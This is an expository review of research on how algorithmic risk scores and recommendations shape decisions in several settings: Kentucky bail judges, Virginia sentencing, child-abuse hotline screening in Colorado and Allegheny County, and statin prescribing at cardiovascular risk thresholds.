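Albright's explanation begins with the difference in how visible judges' mistakes are. The public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have returned to court without trouble. Judges who care about their reputations, especially elected judges like Kentucky's, therefore have a reason to require money bail too often.

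In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs. Let p be the probability that a defendant will misbehave if released without having to pay, and M the cost to the judge when that happens. Let d be the probability that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail, and J the cost to the judge of keeping someone there. The judge requires money when

p × M > d × J

and rearranging this gives

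p > (d × J) / M.

If half of defendants cannot pay bail, J is 1 and M is 5, the judge requires money bail when the risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to release halves M, because the judge can blame the legislature when something goes wrong, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge then releases a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although the judge's estimate of that risk has not changed. Albright told McKay that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

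Ignoring a recommendation could also increase the blame. Albright describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who later committed a deadly crime. Critics said, among other things, that the decision had gone against the risk assessment. In New York City, after a change in the bail laws, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. These cases show that blame matters to officials but can't show how much of Kentucky's increase it explains.

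### Other explanations for the increase

Albright's results suggest that recommendations do more than tell judges the risk, because judges who already knew the risk band still changed their decisions. The results do not show that blame was the reason, since anything that made leniency easier for judges, or harshness harder, would have had the same effect. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright describes the finding more broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

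After the law took effect, a judge who wanted to require money bail from a low- or moderate-risk defendant had to explain why. Albright notes that a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. But the whole decision took only a few minutes, and even a small demand can make one option easier than the other. The Pennsylvania oncologists faced a similar demand when they had to tick a box to decline a reminder, and their behaviour changed a good deal.

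The duty was heavier in some drug cases, where a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense for which conviction may result in presumptive probation*, directs courts to document their reasons for denying release. If having to justify decisions caused the increase, the increase should be larger in those cases than in others with the same score. Albright does not report that comparison, which would be hard to interpret anyway because the same section also contains a firmer instruction to release.

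Another possibility is that some judges simply obeyed the law, without thinking about who would take the blame. The general section on bail, *Pretrial release and bail options*, provides that if a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order" release on the defendant's own promise or on an unsecured bond, which requires no money up front. But most judges can't have regarded this instruction as binding, because an increase of 15 points from 31% means that judges still required money from more than half of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The wording also allows judges to avoid the instruction by deciding that a defendant with a low score is dangerous after all.

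Even if authority explains only part of the increase, the 30 to 40% figure may be too high for recommendations that are not written into law. A judge who ignores a legislature is in a different position from a loan officer who ignores a suggestion from the bank's software.

The recommendation may also have given judges information about risk. A judge who sees "moderate" knows that the defendant is riskier than someone in the low band, but not how risky. On learning that the legislature thought moderate-risk defendants should be released, the judge might reasonably infer that their chance of misconduct was lower than the word suggests. Albright's model excludes this explanation by assuming that judges who knew the band had nothing more to learn about risk. The explanation is plausible for cases with a score of 13, but not for people with no record who faced minor charges, because judges already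 knew they were safe.

Evidence from other places on the role of blame is not decisive. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. This fits the idea that judges follow advice when they fear criticism. But judges might also become harsher before an election without any advice, and because the advice was to detain, the two explanations are difficult to tell apart.

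Albright also cites a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed. The mistakes were unrelated to the facts about the defendant, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judge. It may have done so because it shielded the judge from criticism or because the judge believed it was correct.

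### A model of reluctance to override

McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), developed a more general theory that does not depend on anyone being blamed. In their model, a recommendation can change what the decision-maker believes about the risk, and it can also become a default that the decision-maker is reluctant to depart from. That reluctance might come from the prospect of an audit. It might also be psychological, because people tend to feel a loss more keenly when they measure it against a reference point, which a recommendation can supply.

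Suppose a judge counts releasing a defendant who then misbehaves as a loss of 10 units, and detaining any defendant as a loss of 2. Without a recommendation, the judge detains defendants whose risk of misbehaving is above 20%. Now suppose that overriding a recommendation adds a loss of 1 unit. If the recommendation is to release, the loss from detaining rises to 3 units and the threshold rises to 30%. If the recommendation is to detain, releasing adds a loss of 1 unit and the threshold falls to 10%.

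Reluctance to override a recommendation can keep judges from acting on what they know. For example, a score might mark a defendant for detention, but the judge knows that his employer has promised to drive him to court, and so puts the risk at 15%. Without a recommendation, the judge would release him, because 15% is below the judge's own threshold of 20%. A recommendation to detain lowers that threshold to 10%, so he stays in jail. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that decision-makers will follow recommendations too closely, and they suggest withholding advice in some cases to leave room for human judgement.

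Albright sees a benefit in the same mechanism. If judges jail too many people because mistaken detentions go unseen, a recommendation to release can push them towards the decision that the public would prefer. The two views are compatible, because discouraging overrides improves decisions when the legislature's threshold is better than the judge's and damages them when the judge knows something important that the score leaves out. Kentucky happened to do roughly what McLaughlin and Spiess suggest. It gave no advice about high-risk defendants, and bail decisions for that group hardly changed.

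### How long the effect lasted

The Intercept (2020) reports that in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that the change wore off over the following years as judges went back to their earlier habits.

The blame explanation does not easily account for this fading, because the recommendation remained in law and a judge could still have pointed to the legislature years later. The fading is easier to explain if judges were responding to the novelty of the law or to the attention around it. The blame explanation could still be right if judges learned from experience that voters would hold them responsible anyway. Albright's data end in June 2013, when Kentucky was about to adopt a different score, so her estimates cover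 only the first two years.

Stevenson also found that far fewer people left jail because of the law than the change in bail would suggest. Defendants who can afford bail go home whether or not the judge requires money. As a hypothetical example, suppose that judges stop requiring money from 15 defendants in every 100, and that 10 of the 15 would have paid. Then only five more people go free. Stevenson likewise found a large change in the type of bail but a small increase in releases. The recommendation had a clear effect on judges' actions, but its effect on outcomes was mixed, because some people were spared jail while missed court dates and crimes before trial rose.

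### Differences by race

Before the law, judges granted lenient bail to about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants with low or moderate scores and by 9.4 points for Black defendants. A gap therefore opened between white and Black defendants with identical scores, even though judges received the same recommendation for both.

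Black defendants had higher scores on average, mainly because more of them had missed court dates or had felony or violent convictions. If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 percentage points, so most of it came from judges overriding the recommendation.

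Albright found that the racial difference in these figures came mostly from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges overriding the recommendation more often for Black defendants. When she allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Judges in that handful of counties followed the recommendation less often, for white and Black defendants alike. Stevenson had similarly found no effect on racial disparities in detention after she accounted for different trends across regions.

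Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection, but these counties probably also differ in size, crime and jail crowding. Whatever the reason, the statewide recommendation increased a racial gap because some judges used it more than others. A strict rule would have produced the smaller gap of 3.3 points, but it would also have prevented judges from departing from the score for good reasons.

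### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia uses risk assessment at a later stage, when judges sentence people for non-violent felonies. The state wanted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so the assessment recommends an alternative sentence for those with low scores. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report that the reforms in both Virginia and Kentucky had little or no effect on the number of people in jail or prison, even though the tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the advice.

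In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found the same variation in Virginia by combining sentencing data with a survey of judges. Judges differed widely in how much they used the assessment and were divided over whether it belonged in sentencing at all. Virginia's assessment, which many people regard as a national model, gives judges an explicit recommendation, so a recommendation is not enough to make them act alike.

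In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges did use the scores, giving longer sentences than before to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. These changes largely cancelled out, as in the British study of kidney referrals. Reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time, much as in Kentucky.

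Part of the reason was that judges and the assessment treated young offenders differently. Young people reoffend more often, so the assessment gives them higher scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame, and they went on giving them lighter sentences. Those judges may have understood the risk well. They were weighing it against blame, which the score was not designed to measure, so a more accurate prediction would not have changed their minds.

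### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia each introduced their reforms statewide at once, so researchers have to infer what would have happened without them. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports early results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, a score that Kentucky adopted in 2013 and that more than 40 American counties use. According to Albright, it adds up whole-number weights for nine risk factors, which its designers derived from 750,000 cases.

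The judge received the scores and a bail recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the rest without them. Imai and colleagues found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They also found evidence, which they called only suggestive, that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

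The Wisconsin trial compared a score and advice with neither, while Albright compared a score and advice with a score alone, so this result does not necessarily contradict Albright's. The thresholds also differed. Kentucky's legislature recommended lenient bail in about 90% of cases when judges were granting it in about a third, so judges who followed the advice had to change many decisions. In Dane County, most defendants were already going home without paying cash, so a recommendation could change fewer decisions. The Dutch hospitals that adopted the HEART score were in a similar position.

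The trial may also understate the effect, because it randomised cases, not judges. What the judge learned from the assessment could carry over to cases without it, as may have happened with the rural residents and their chest-pain cards. Still, the trial is the best evidence against assuming that any recommendation will change what judges do. Kentucky's recommendation may be unusual because it was backed by a statute and called for a large change.

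### Whether overrides improve decisions

Judges often override recommendations. This is a problem if they are reacting to something irrelevant, but may not be if they know something relevant that the score omits. It is hard to tell which from court records, because when a judge overrides a recommendation to release and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime.

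Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges who handled similar cases but released different shares of defendants. They used the differences to estimate what would have happened, if released, to people whom some judges detained, and then compared each judge's overrides with the decisions the algorithm alone would have made. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had chosen cases to override at random.

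The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant facts the algorithm did not have, while the weaker judges overreacted to dramatic events. For example, Albright mentions the same researchers' finding that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. The arrest is irrelevant to the next defendant's case, but it reminds the judge how a release can go wrong.

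Angelova and colleagues judged overrides by whether they prevented misconduct. That test would be unfair to the Virginia judges who were lenient to young people for moral reasons. It is more reasonable for bail decisions in the courts in the study, where judges are legally supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct and to release most defendants.

The Wisconsin trial was less favorable to the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used its data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. One possible explanation is that the Dane County judge resembled the skilled minority in the other study, though the two studies also used different scores and different ways of counting mistakes. A court can't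 decide whether to discourage overrides from either result alone, because the answer depends on its own judges and score.

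## Social workers screening reports of child abuse

Teachers, police officers and doctors in the United States must report suspected child abuse or neglect, usually by calling a hotline. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, put the number of reports at about four million a year. Social workers have a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the home. A needless investigation is intrusive and can be traumatic, but failing to investigate can leave a child in danger. Agencies don't have the staff to visit every reported family.

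Several American counties give social workers who screen reports of child abuse a score that estimates, from government records, how likely a child is to be in foster care within two years. Workers in the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial got the score without a recommendation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the default is to investigate reports with the highest scores.

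### A score without advice

The Colorado trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning and discussed each new report until they agreed on what to do. Grimon and Mills randomised households rather than teams, so the same team could see a score for one family and none for the next.

The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest score in the household most prominently. A corner of the screen showed the probability of removal from home, which was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The tool didn't recommend an investigation at any score. Teams were free to ignore it, but they mentioned the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. They seem to have discussed the score but never the probability.

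The score summarised the family's history, nearly all of which workers could already look up. It took no account of what the caller had just alleged. Workers learned in training that state law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and that a long history does not justify an investigation if the new allegation would not legally count as abuse or neglect.

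Overall, teams investigated about 30% of the children, whether or not they saw the score. In the control group, the investigation rate was roughly the same at every score, and showing teams the score hardly changed this.

Yet the children whose teams could see a score later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or 0.03 fewer visits per child from an average of 0.17. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer visits to 2% more. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

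This evidence is promising but fragile. All six components of the index fell, but none of the falls was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. Grimon and Mills had specified the components in advance but not the method of combining them. In a January 2025 version of the paper, they had estimated the fall in injuries at 29%. New reports about the same children did not clearly decline, and the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals from home. The result is supported by the 11% of children assigned to the score for whom the team tried to open it and found it temporarily unavailable, because these children fared about as well as the control group.

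### How outcomes could improve without following the score

Suppose 100 children have the same score and ten of them are in immediate danger. A team that spends most of its meeting assembling family histories investigates 30 children, including three of the ten. If the histories are already summarised, the team pays closer attention to the new allegation and also investigates 30 children, but these include six of the ten. The number of investigations and the average score of the children investigated stay the same, but the team visits three more children in danger.

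Grimon and Mills found several signs of a change like this. Among children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen a score. No investigator visited either group at that point, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognising which children were safe, although it is just short of statistically significant. Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children sent by teams with the score and 6% of those sent by teams without it. Teams with the score also wrote more often about custody, siblings and whether a problem was new or old.

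The rural residents with chest-pain cards may have benefited similarly, by learning which facts deserved attention. If so, the exact score may matter less than being prompted to consider a family's history. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

The estimated fall in injuries is large if it came only from investigating different children. If teams redirected a third of their investigations, ten children in every 100 would be investigated in place of ten others. To produce the overall fall, those ten would have to avoid an average of about 0.34 hospital visits each for injuries, twice the average child's total, and the ten no longer investigated would have to come to no extra harm. That is possible if a few children account for much of the harm. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index did fall by about 60%, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that analysis.

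Workers also had a good reason not to investigate strictly in order of risk. As with preventive drugs, the benefit of a visit is the risk multiplied by the fraction of harm the visit would prevent. For example, one child might have a 40% risk of serious harm, but an investigator came last month and another visit would prevent only 5% of that harm. A second child might have a 15% risk and a new allegation, and a visit would prevent 20% of the harm. Visiting 100 children like the first would prevent two cases of serious harm, compared with three for 100 children like the second. In the Colorado county, 30% of children with the highest score had been investigated in the previous year.

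Grimon and Mills used the trial data to estimate what a mandatory threshold would have added. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. Requiring teams to investigate every child with that score might therefore have helped a good deal without the tool, but much less with it. The comparison involves few children, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

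In a second randomised trial, decisions did move towards the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors kept their discretion, so this is further evidence that a score can change decisions without a binding rule. The results may differ from Colorado's because teams there decided only whether to open an investigation, a choice that depends heavily on the caller's allegation.

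### Allegheny County's default

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its tool in August 2016. Before then, staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases and screened out 27% of the highest-risk ones, according to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The tool applies to reports of neglect, truancy, parental drug use and similar concerns. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of reports of physical or sexual abuse, whatever the score.

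In the original version, the tool flagged a report as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child scored 18 or more for the risk of removal from home. Staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. For reports below the threshold, staff saw only the score.

The county has since extended the rule to low scores. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes a "high-risk protocol" for scores of 18 to 20 where a child under 16 lives in the household, and a "low-risk protocol" for scores of 1 to 12 where every child is at least seven. The software preselects an investigation under the high-risk protocol and no investigation under the low-risk protocol, and supervisors can override either default. For high-risk reports, the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of the score. The presentation is therefore directive at the extremes and assistive in between.

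Staff often overrode the default. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they followed it for 61% of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018, which implies they overrode it for 39%. The department's 2024 review cites an early study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins. The two figures may not cover the same reports.

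Decisions still changed after the county introduced the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the investigation rate for reports that met the threshold rose from 58% to 71%, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) found that, with a later version, the overall investigation rate rose by about two percentage points, mostly because of reports under the high-risk protocol. Both studies compare decisions before and after the change. The county changed other policies along with the tool, and the later study also overlaps with the pandemic, so Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince could not isolate the tool's effect.

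### When the displayed score was wrong

For more than a year after the launch, the software often retrieved a zero where a family's records contained another value, so it displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), an extended version of the study, covers 10,946 reports from this period. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though most errors were small.

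The table shows how often workers investigated when the display was right and when it was wrong, using the figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues.

| What workers saw | Recalculated score | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Same as displayed, or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory flag | All flagged reports | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Below the threshold, so the flag was wrong | 57% |

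Workers were good at noticing risk that the score understated. They investigated about twice as many reports when a displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low as when it was correct or too high. These extra investigations seem justified, because more than half led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% for other reports with the same displayed scores. Workers also investigated reports that should have been flagged about as often as reports that were flagged, even when the displayed score understated the risk of removal by more than 12 points.

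There is much less evidence on false alarms. Workers investigated 57% of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. But Fogliato and colleagues count only 41 wrongly flagged reports, so the true rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%. They also found that workers were more likely to investigate these reports than similar ones without a flag, and that the investigations were less likely to lead to services. Workers may therefore have resisted some wrong flags while following others. In interviews mentioned in the 2024 review, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it.

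The errors also cast doubt on how much the default had changed decisions. According to Fogliato and colleagues, 2,849 reports met the threshold, but the flag didn't appear on 1,958 of them. Workers investigated the flagged and unflagged reports at about the same rate, so the flag can't be the main reason investigations of high-risk reports rose. Most of the unflagged reports still displayed fairly high scores, which may have been enough to prompt an investigation.

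All of these comparisons are weaker because the errors were not random. Missing records could lower scores only for families that had records, and calls about those families may also have been more alarming. Workers could then have investigated because of the call, without noticing that the score was wrong. That would still show that they were not following the score blindly, but it would be weaker evidence that they could detect a software error.

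### What wrong scores imply for a binding rule

The case for letting workers use discretion is strongest when the alternative is a rule that closes cases automatically. More than half of the displayed scores were too low, and workers investigated around 30% of the reports with the very lowest displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers had investigated only a very small fraction of the reports with the lowest recalculated scores. A binding rule to screen out low-scoring reports would have left children without a visit when their family's score was wrongly low, and hotline workers could not have corrected the mistake.

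A binding rule to investigate high scores would have done less damage during this period. It would have added investigations for the 18 or so wrongly flagged families whom workers left alone, and staff could still have investigated anyone below the threshold. Its main drawback would have been requiring investigations of correctly flagged reports that workers had chosen not to investigate. Some of those families had probably had a recent visit or faced an allegation that was not serious. In other cases, the worker may have been wrong not to investigate. Nobody has shown how many reports belong in each group.

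A strict rule would also have widened the racial gap in investigations. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that if the county had investigated only the reports with the highest displayed scores, it would have investigated 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others. Workers with the tool investigated 62% and 53%. In Kentucky, however, strictly following the recommendation would have narrowed the racial gap, so discretion does not reliably make decisions more or less equal.

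Allegheny's screeners seem to have used their discretion better than most of the judges whose overrides Angelova and colleagues studied. This may be partly because the screeners heard the allegation, which the score omitted, and could open the original records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that workers who use the score from the start may not learn to read the records as well, which would make them less likely to catch errors in the score.

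## Long-term disease risk given to patients and their doctors

A doctor tells a 55-year-old woman that she has a 12% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. She understands that about 12 in 100 women like her will have one, but she can't tell whether 12% is high. Unlike an emergency doctor, who can compare a new patient with hundreds of earlier ones, she has nobody to compare herself with. She feels well, and she has to decide whether to take a pill every day for years and perhaps change what she eats.

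The psychologist Christopher Hsee's evaluability hypothesis is that people give even an important number little weight in a decision if they can't judge how good or bad it is. A reference point makes the number easier to judge. Hsee contrasted separate evaluation, in which people see one option alone, with joint evaluation, in which they see several side by side. The woman might pay little attention to 12% on its own but worry if she saw it beside a friend's 4%. In slides published by the National Cancer Institute (2020), the psychologist Ellen Peters suggests other ways to make a number meaningful, such as star ratings and labelled categories.

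A treatment threshold is more useful for making a decision than an average risk. A woman who knows her own risk and learns that the average at her age is 4% can tell whether hers is high, but not whether a drug is worth taking. If she also learns that doctors recommend the drug above 10%, she knows what they would advise.

### Labels and the level at which doctors worry

*Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009) reports four experiments in which Peters and colleagues added boundary lines and evaluative labels to some graphs of health-care quality. People who saw the additions made more use of the numbers in their judgements, and those who were less comfortable with numbers were less influenced by an irrelevant mood. The effect appeared in varied groups of adults. In a conference abstract on the same work, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2008) explained that patients may be unable to use numbers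 without help from whoever provides them. These experiments show that labels can make people pay attention to a number, but doing so does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, compared labels with something closer to a threshold. They asked 1,618 American adults from an internet panel to imagine reading their own blood test results online. The tests measured alanine aminotransferase (ALT), used to check the liver; creatinine, used to check the kidneys; and platelets, which help blood to clot. Each person saw a result slightly outside the standard range for each test, and later a much more extreme one.

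The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays, each showing the result on a line with the standard range marked. One had no other guidance, one added coloured blocks with labels such as "borderline high", and one used a colour gradient. The fourth had a mark further along the line, labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here", which the researchers call a harm anchor. The table shows how many people said they would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital after seeing the slightly abnormal result.

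| Test | Standard range only | Labelled blocks | Colour gradient | Harm anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT | 56% | 58% | 48% | 35% |
| Creatinine | 57% | 54% | 52% | 35% |
| Platelets | 50% | 53% | 52% | 44% |

For the first two tests, the harm anchor cut the number of people who would seek urgent help by more than a third, while the labels made almost no difference. A label such as "borderline high" indicates that a result is abnormal, which the standard range already showed, but not whether it calls for action. The risk categories in the REVEAL-HF alert didn't indicate that either.

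The anchor hardly changed people's ratings of the extreme values, so it did not make them complacent about dangerous results. Its effect on ratings of platelet results was small and could be due to chance. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that anchors help most with unfamiliar tests that have a wide range of possible values.

More reference points do not always help people interpret a test result. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*, a systematic review, describes a study by Scherer and colleagues in which people judged the urgency of a result more accurately when they saw only the goal range than when they also saw the standard range.

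Participants in the harm-anchor experiment responded to imaginary results, and a blood test taken today differs from a forecast for the next ten years. Someone also has to choose where to put the anchor. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues consulted clinicians to choose theirs, and they acknowledge that clinicians may reasonably disagree and that the right level depends on the patient. The woman with a 12% risk would probably be alarmed by an anchor at 10% and reassured by one at 20%.

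### Trials of heart-risk scores

Doctors have given patients estimates like hers for decades. *Risk scoring for the primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Karmali, Persell and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 41 trials with 194,035 participants for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. The trials compared usual care with providing a cardiovascular risk score, mostly in people who had never had heart disease or a stroke. The table shows the effects on prescribing, risk factors and disease separately.

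| Outcome | Trials | Usual care | Score provided | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or stronger cholesterol drugs, higher-risk people | 11 | 10.7% | 15.7% | Ratio 1.47 (1.15 to 1.87) |
| New or stronger blood pressure drugs, higher-risk people | 8 | 11.4% | 17.2% | Ratio 1.51 (1.08 to 2.11) |
| Total cholesterol | 12 | – | – | 0.10 mmol/L lower (0.00 to 0.20) |
| Systolic blood pressure | 16 | – | – | 2.8 mmHg lower (1.4 to 4.2) |
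| Heart disease or stroke | 3 | 5.3% | 5.4% | Ratio 1.01 (0.95 to 1.08) |

Prescribing rose by about half, risk factors improved slightly, and disease did not detectably change. The last result is weak evidence against a benefit, because a modest rise in prescribing prevents few events. If five more people in every 100 took a drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, the ratio would be about 0.99, which is well within the confidence interval even though the three trials had 99,070 participants in total.

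The review provides little evidence about a score on its own, because most trials combined it with other help. Patients received educational material in 31 trials and nurse counselling in 11, and 27 trials gave doctors or patients a decision-support tool. Only a few trials added just one kind of help. The extra prescribing could therefore be due to the advice, the counselling or the score. Karmali and colleagues also excluded 16 trials because they had no usual-care group. Every group in those trials received a score, so some of them might have shown what advice adds.

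Karmali and colleagues rated the evidence as low quality for every outcome in the table. They judged only three of the 41 trials to have a low risk of bias across most of their criteria, and the effects on cholesterol and blood pressure varied widely between trials. One of those three trials, with 435 participants, did find an effect. In the group given scores, 22.5% had a later test showing that their LDL cholesterol (the harmful kind) had fallen by more than 30 mg/dL, compared with 16.1% under usual care. The researchers had not arranged follow-up tests for everyone, so some of the difference could be because the scores led to more testing rather than lower cholesterol.

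### How guidelines choose a statin cut-off

Statins lower cholesterol and do more good for patients at higher risk. *Regression discontinuity design to evaluate the effect of statins on myocardial infarction* (Odden, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of trials in which statins reduced serious coronary events by 24%. If the same fraction applied to all cardiovascular events, treating 100 people for ten years would prevent about three events if each person had a 12% risk, and about five if each had a 20% risk. A guideline committee sets a treatment threshold by deciding how many prevented events justify giving the drug to all 100.

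In Britain, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) set the risk threshold for statin treatment at 20% in 2008 and lowered it to 10% in 2014. The change made 4.5 million more people eligible, according to *Impact of lowering the risk threshold for statin treatment on statin prescribing* (Pate, Emsley and van Staa, 2020). A woman whose risk stayed at 12% would have been below the threshold in 2013 and above it a year later.

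Other attempts to set the threshold have produced different answers. *Global variation of risk thresholds for initiating statins for primary prevention* uses a model to estimate that the benefits of statins outweigh the harms from a risk of 13% to 31% for men and 19% to 36% for women, depending on age and country. Under those thresholds, the woman should not take a statin. Germany adopted a 10% threshold in December 2024. *Determining cost-saving risk thresholds for statin use* supports that decision on the grounds that statins save money at about that level of risk. A patient who cares mainly about side effects has little reason to use a threshold based on savings to the health system.

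Many guidelines recommend a score without saying which treatment should follow from it. Jing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined 46 guidelines in *Recommendations for prediction models in clinical practice guidelines for cardiovascular diseases* and found that only ten recommended prognostic models for clinical decisions, such as choosing treatment, as well as for assessing risk. They also rated only 40% of the studies behind the recommended models as having a low risk of bias. Poorly made models are more likely to be badly calibrated, and poor calibration matters more once a guideline attaches a cut-off to the model.

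### Prescribing on either side of 20%

*Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* (Scott, Redaniel and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the old 20% cut-off affected prescribing by comparing British patients on either side of it, much as Albright did with defendants in Kentucky. The study included 31,649 patients whose doctors had used a score called QRISK between 2010 and 2013 and recorded a ten-year risk between 10% and 30%. None had taken statins before.

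Within 60 days, doctors prescribed a statin to 9.7% of patients with a score of 19 and 18.1% of patients with a score of 20. After allowing for the gradual rise in prescribing with risk, Scott and colleagues estimated the jump at 9.0 percentage points (interval 7.8 to 10.3). The cut-off roughly doubled prescribing among patients close to it. Since doctors had a score for patients on both sides of the cut-off, the jump is good evidence that a threshold affects prescribing beyond the effect of the risk estimate alone.

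Scott and colleagues, unlike Albright, made no comparison with the years before the guideline, so some doctors might have treated 20% as a natural dividing line even without the guideline. They checked whether doctors had altered scores to move patients across the cut-off and found no sign of it.

Most patients above the cut-off still did not start a statin. Within 60 days, doctors had prescribed a statin to 21% of patients with scores from 20 to 30. About 27% of this group had a recorded reason to avoid statins. Even if every prescription went to the remaining patients, only about 29% of them were prescribed one. When a patient had no prescription, the records don't show whether the doctor never offered a statin or the patient declined it.

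Practices differed in how closely they followed the guideline. In those that Scott and colleagues classed as "adhering", prescribing rose from 13.3% at a score of 19 to 32.7% at a score of 20. But the researchers selected these practices for their larger jump, so the figures do not show what a typical practice could achieve.

In practices that followed the cut-off, starting a statin because of it lowered total cholesterol by an estimated 1.3 mmol/L (interval 0.7 to 1.9), though only a third of patients had a follow-up test. The estimates for cardiovascular disease and death were too imprecise to show whether starting a statin reduced either.

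Odden and colleagues studied British patients aged 65 and over and found a larger difference in prescribing. By the end of 2011, 11.9% of those below the 20% cut-off had started a statin, compared with 35.4% of those at or above it. That comparison includes patients far from the cut-off, so it combines the effects of the guideline and of higher risk. Among patients within five points of the cut-off, the rate of heart attacks was 21% lower above it than below it, but the interval ran from 56% lower to 43% higher.

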